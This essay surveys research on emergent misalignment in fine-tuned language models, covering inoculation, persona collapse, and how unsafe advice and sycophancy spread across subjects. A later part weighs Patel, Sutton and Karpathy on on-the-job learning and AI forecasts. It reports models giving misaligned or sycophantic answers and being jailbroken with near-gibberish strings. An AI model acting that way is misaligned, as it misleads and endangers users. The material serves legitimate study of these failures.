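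The problem is smaller when training is closer to how companies train their models. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned once the training instruction was restored, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. Anthropic researchers had reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their own reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. They measured this reduction without the training instruction, so it doesn't rule out conditional misalignment.

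### A damaged repertoire

Marks and colleagues' account suggests that bad training changes which character the model plays but not its ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026) proposed in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that bad training also damages this ability. They asked models to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 people, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered each question ten times as each person, giving a rating from 0 to 5.

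The extra training made the characters' judgements cruder. The share of GPT-4o's answers at one end of the scale was 19% before it, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent, giving different answers to the same question. Across four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so most of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

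Costa and Vicente also asked the original models to play toxic characters. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while most models trained on insecure code rated both highly when answering as themselves. This is evidence against the simplest version of the account, in which the Assistant simply becomes a villain. Inside one model, the differences between characters spread over fewer directions after insecure training, though this was clear only in the last layers. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could both shift towards a darker character and become worse at telling characters apart.

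### What would count against the account

Chatbots also make mistakes that no ordinary person would make. Some that can solve much harder mathematical problems have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, and apologised for the confusion. Researchers can also make models comply with harmful requests by adding near-gibberish that would be unlikely to persuade a person.

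Marks and colleagues reply by considering why an author would write a character's mistake. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. Only a line written for some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to the reader, would count against their account. They think the strange mistakes come mostly from the author's limits. They compare the contradiction about 3 + 5 to an actor given inconsistent stage directions, and the gibberish strings to getting the author drunk.

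These replies are plausible, but they invite the objection that the account can explain any result. If a chatbot doesn't act like a person, one can still say that it is playing a character, only badly. For example, Tan and colleagues' third set of training data contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but it also caused some emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model inferred bad intentions behind these answers. But if the model had stayed friendly, one could have explained this just as easily, since people with odd tastes are usually harmless. Under Yudkowsky's scoring rule, an account gets no credit for a result if it would have fit the opposite result equally well.

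Marks and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between asking a question about dice and asking for help with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the coin result that led to the dice question 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Because the user is writing the message, not the Assistant, a model that only predicts text should have chosen the two results about equally often, as the pretrained version did. The Assistant's preferences may have affected how the model predicts other text, or the model may have preferences of its own, separate from the character's. Marks and colleagues say that such observations give little evidence for choosing between views like these.

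They present the account as a useful way of thinking, are unsure how complete it is, and ask others to test it. They also make some predictions that could turn out false. They expect dangerous behaviour in chatbots to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, not from motives alien to people. They also expect that including stories about admirable AI systems in pretraining will improve a model, and cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour had the expected effects.

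Their reply about mistakes could also be tested. If the pretrained model can't count the letters in "strawberry" in any setting, the Assistant's mistake comes from the model's lack of ability. If the model counts them correctly when writing as a teacher but not as the Assistant, lack of ability doesn't adequately explain the mistake.

### A line from one subject to another

Experimenters can also measure how far a character's behaviour spreads without settling what the character is. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on bad answers about one subject, such as medicine. They then counted the models' bad answers about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. One set of experiments used unsafe advice and another used sycophancy. A "persona" here means only a consistent pattern of behaviour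 that one can describe briefly.

They varied the learning rate and other settings, so that some models learned the behaviour well and others hardly at all. The rates in the two subjects followed a simple formula:

z(rate in the new subject) = α + β × z(rate in the training subject)

The function z, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have little room to move. α sets the height of the line, and the slope β describes how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it.

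Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, z is 0, so the formula gives −0.5, or a 31% rate of unsafe advice about home repairs. If the medical rate rises to 84%, z is 1, and the formula gives −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, or a 54% rate for home repairs.

For each pair of subjects, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in all 14 main fits and 0.97 from medicine to home repairs. Changing the learning rate or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line. These settings therefore reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly by making the model learn less unsafe advice in the first place.

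The slope changed when they trained only some of the layers. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. They also compared models that had learned the unsafe behaviour about equally well. Among models that showed it at least half the time in the training subject, training the last layers instead of the first typically lowered the rate in other subjects by 28 percentage points. Among models with low rates in the training subject, there was little difference.

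Predicting results for a new model is harder than fitting a line to models already measured. Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, meaning the line predicted worse than the model's own average would have. Unsafe advice hardly spread from extreme sports to medicine in OLMo-3, which had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

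The rates also depend on how the answers are judged. Mukherjee and colleagues scored more than half a million answers using both their own definition of "unsafe" and Betley and colleagues' definition of "misaligned". They found 25.4% of the answers unsafe and 4.3% misaligned. The straight-line relationship appeared with both definitions, so it is more robust than any particular rate.

Someone who thinks in terms of characters would expect a model that gives reckless medical advice to be reckless about home repairs too. That expectation was right, and it suggested what to measure. But it doesn't explain why models from different companies followed nearly the same line, or why training the last layers spread the behaviour less than training the first. It also doesn't explain why sycophancy spread almost equally to every subject, whichever layers were trained, while unsafe advice didn't.

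The line may not have much to do with characters. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found the same kind of relationship between classifiers' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on unfamiliar data. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained one of their models to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Here too, training the earlier layers gave steeper slopes, although this task involves neither bad advice nor flattery.

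Nobody yet knows why the choice of layers matters. One guess is that some layers contain the features for broad traits. To check this, Mukherjee and colleagues added an "unsafe" direction to the activity of one layer at a time, without changing any weights. Adding it to the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, but the slopes showed no consistent trend from the first layers to the last.

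## Learning on the job: predicting what language models lack

Marks and colleagues used ordinary ideas about character to explain what chatbots had learned. People also use ordinary ideas about learning to forecast what chatbots won't be able to do. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made such a forecast in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that office workers are valuable mainly because they improve with practice, and that language models would not replace most of them until the models could improve the same way.

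### Learning the saxophone from notes

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel asks us to imagine a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and immediately tries to play Charlie Parker. After each failure the teacher improves the notes. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, but Patel thought it was the only way users could teach a language model.

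Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to do small jobs for the podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work 5 out of 10. When he wrote an essay with a model, its early suggestions were bad. They became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, but the model lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Developers can train a model further by reinforcement, but Patel's human editors had improved by noticing small things, without anyone having to design a separate training course for each part of their work.

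Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that AI would probably automate such work within five years even if progress stopped. Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to existing models, but the first GPT model had come out only about seven years earlier. He expected a sudden jump in usefulness once someone solved the problem, because copies of one model could work in every job and pool what they learned.

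This argument depends heavily on the choice of instrument. Playing the saxophone requires skill with the lips and fingers, which nobody can acquire by reading, and the pupils are beginners. Nurses hand over patients at the end of a shift partly through written notes, which works because the next nurse already knows how to nurse. A pretrained model may be more like the nurse in some jobs and more like the pupil in others, so two people could reach opposite forecasts by choosing different comparisons.

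Patel partly allowed for this. He expected written summaries to work badly outside software engineering, and he had seen them fail even there, though most of that work is already text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the reason for the change was missing from the summary.

### A worker who improves and a model that doesn't

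The argument also depends on how good a model is to begin with. Suppose a new employee does a job at 4 out of 10 and each week closes 10% of the remaining gap to 9. These numbers are invented, but the curve is the exponential one that psychologists have fitted to practice:

employee's score after t weeks = 9 − 5 × 0.9ᵗ

A model that scores 5 and never improves is ahead of the employee for the first two weeks. The employee overtakes it by the third week and scores 8.7 after 26 weeks. But if the next model scores 9 on its first day, the employee never catches up, even though that model doesn't learn on the job either.

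So Patel's premise, that models don't learn the way workers do, leads to his conclusion only in jobs where better general training can't raise the starting score far enough. General training might be enough for mathematics, because the right answers are the same for everyone. But an editor has to learn what a particular employer likes, which may not be in any training text.

In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job was very useful, but thought that something else limited models in most tasks. In programming, he thought they fell short of people who had three hours to work, mainly because the models got confused or were bad at acting on their own.

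Greenblatt also doubted that people learn on the job in a fundamentally different way from models. A worker notices that something went well or badly and adjusts, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but these are differences of degree. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as many. If models learned as efficiently as people, that much computing would make them vastly superhuman. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples.

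Another reply came from a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, who gave even odds that models would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. The co-writer argued that once AI could program better than people, it would speed up research, and an advance expected in 2032 might arrive within months.

### Squirrels and schools

Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, made a more radical claim in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He thinks language models are the wrong starting point because they learn from examples of what people did. He said supervised learning, or training on examples that come with the right answer, "is not something that happens in nature". A baby waves its hands, makes sounds and sees what happens, without anyone showing it which muscle movements to make. Squirrels learn about their world without going to school,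 and Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel objected that people do go to school. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic hunters could never work out by reasoning alone how to catch a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception and shouldn't shape a theory of learning. He accepted Henrich's account but called culture a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

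These concessions matter more for Patel's forecast than for Sutton's theory, because the forecast is about accountants and video editors, who have learned a great deal from other people. Although squirrels are good evidence that an animal can learn without labelled examples, they are poor evidence that a machine can learn accountancy that way.

Sutton also said that a language model is never surprised. If a user gives an unexpected reply, the model doesn't change. Patel answered that pretraining consists of predicting the next word and adjusting after a wrong guess. Sutton's point is stronger for a model in use, whose weights normally stay fixed, than for one in pretraining.

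His best argument for learning on the job is what he calls the big world hypothesis, which doesn't depend on animals. The world is too large for anyone to teach a learner everything in advance, so the learner has to pick up the details of its own surroundings as it goes, including the preferences of the people it works with. This explains why the employee in the example above might keep an advantage over a much better model.

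### Does Sutton break his own rule?

Many developers of language models cite an earlier essay by Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in support of their approach. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and speech recognition had begun to do so in the 1970s. Sutton warned that "building in how we think we think" helps at first but eventually holds back progress.

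Sutton can tell developers to copy the way animals learn without contradicting his essay. In it, he objects to building in what minds contain, such as a grandmaster's knowledge of openings or a theory of how objects take up space. He asks for machines that "can discover like we can" and recommends building in methods of discovery, and trial and error is one of these.

However, the essay doesn't support the argument from squirrels, because it judges methods by whether they keep improving with more computing power, not by whether they resemble animal learning. The defeated chess researchers had complained that people don't play chess by brute force. The complaint that animals don't learn from labelled examples has the same form, and a method can succeed despite it just as easily.

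Another of Sutton's arguments does fit the essay. Language models use enormous amounts of computing, but they also take in a lot of human knowledge, and the supply of human text is limited. A system that learns from its own experience can always get more data. Sutton expects such systems to overtake language models, which would make language models one more example of the bitter lesson.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton said that nothing rules this out in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. He was generalising from a few cases, and later in the interview he said that the bitter lesson describes one period and may not apply to the next 70 years. Patel gave a fuller answer in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some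 thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), where he compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but gave people the means to develop renewable energy.

### Ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to the interview within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025). He agreed with Sutton that animals don't do supervised learning. They may watch others, but nobody moves their limbs for them. The closest example he could think of was a parent guiding a child's hand to eat with a spoon.

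But Karpathy denied that animals learn from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of its birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Evolution has already given its brain a good starting point. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain networks on a huge number of internet documents instead. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". On this view, the lack of supervised learning in animals is weak evidence about whether networks need it, since networks have to make up for the evolution they lack.

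In their account of human values, Pope and Turner assumed that most brain circuits start out more or less random. People can therefore describe the same animals in equally reasonable ways and give developers opposite advice. A zebra that runs on its first day is better evidence about running than about values or office work, so neither side can generalise very far from it.

Karpathy concluded that developers are "summoning ghosts", imperfect imitations of the people who wrote the training text, rather than building animals. Ghosts might become more like animals with further training, or stay as different from animals as planes are from birds. Karpathy still recommended animals as a source of ideas, such as curiosity and play. But in an interview with Patel that October, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy was "very hesitant" to take inspiration from brains, because developers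 aren't running the process that produced them.

Someone can reject the comparison with animals and still accept Patel's premise. In the same interview, which Willison also summarised, Karpathy listed continual learning among the things AI agents lacked, and expected fixing these gaps to take about a decade.

### Notes or weights

A language model can keep what it learns on the job either in text that it reads or in its weights. Using text is easier. Within a session, everything the user has said is part of the model's input, so the model can adapt without changing its weights. For later sessions, an agent can save notes in a file and reread them. Karpathy treats this as a real form of learning that uses text in place of weights.

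Patel's own podcast team used one such arrangement in 2026, with an agent called Grok Bot as a producer, according to an advertisement in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). When his editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. In this account, a human editor still cuts the interview. An advertisement is weak evidence of how well the agent works.

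Storing lessons in the weights is harder, because a change that helps with one task can spoil another. Suppose a tiny network chooses the length of a video clip in minutes:

length = a + b × (1 for client A, 0 for client B)

Client A likes clips of 2 minutes, and the network has learned a = 1 and b = 1, which gives 2. Client B arrives, gets a clip of 1 minute and asks for 3. If we train the network only on B's request, gradient descent raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect on B's clips. B now gets 3 minutes, but A gets 4. The values a = 3 and b = −1 would satisfy both clients, but the network can't learn them from B's request alone.

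Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on A's old requests along with B's new one would prevent it here, but a model with millions of users would require keeping a great many old requests. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a developer adopts a partial solution, fine-tuning a model every week, and later every day, on new data that includes more and more of the model's own work.

Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives their target, which they have not yet reached, as a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. An agent that never stops learning would also have to avoid the loss of plasticity that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured.

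### The forecast in December 2026

On 13 November 2026, Patel announced that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* how many others were revising their predicted dates that month after a report on AI research by the evaluation organisation METR.

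Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that models have done best where someone can check the answer, and that they have shown little sign of asking deep new questions. But he points out that the model solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he thinks most AI research can be checked in the same way.

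On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeated his premise that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He said GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". The premise has therefore held up, at least in his own work. But one podcast is a small sample, and Greenblatt had suggested that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's particular problems if a company offered it as an easy-to-use product.

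The inference from the premise has held up less well than the premise itself. Patel reports that by August 2026 Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Models therefore became extremely useful in some kinds of work without learning as employees do. They started this work so much more capable than before that their lack of improvement on the job mattered much less.

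The inference may still be right in other fields. Patel says that AI remains worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined programming is a small part of an industry that makes up about 1% of the economy. Sutton told him in 2025 that mathematics was a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn how the world responds. That distinction fits the uneven progress of 2026 better than the saxophone example, which gives no reason to expect that mathematics would be easier to automate than editing.

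Patel now expects automated research to supply what the models lack, which is close to what the *AI 2027* author told him in June 2025. They disagreed more about how fast researchers would find a substitute for human learning than about how people learn.

The original forecast is hard to score. The claim about a quarter of white-collar jobs applied only if progress stopped, which it didn't. The bets on 2028 and 2032 are still open. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a forecast of 50% scores −1 bit whichever way it turns out, so we will learn little about Patel's judgement even from the results of those two bets. A probability for every year would have been more informative.

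### Can learning on the job become a number?

Patel's new argument requires researchers, or AI systems doing research, to measure progress. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a fuzzy concept into a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen and how quickly it masters a video game it has never played.

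The video game test partly formalises learning on the job, because it measures improvement with practice in an unfamiliar setting. But it leaves out much of what Patel wanted from an editor. A game gives the player a score, whereas an editor has to learn an employer's taste, which may be vague, may change, and may show only in a remark about last week's episode. A model could learn new games very quickly and still be a poor editor. Wu's objection is therefore weaker for mathematics and games than for the editing work Patel had in mind.

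People who still expect a long wait don't necessarily rely on that job either. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His main doubt is whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research if computing power and real data stay about the same. He puts the chance of such a runaway process over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo agrees that models need too much data, but expects this weakness to "melt away" as research accelerates.

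*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) takes a position between them. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, expects them to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. This will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models dramatically different in nature. If learning on the job requires a new kind of model, faster engineering may not be enough to produce it.

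Erdil nevertheless expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027. This would be good evidence against Patel's premise if the model needed only a few hours with each new game, as a person might, but not if it needed long training on each one first.
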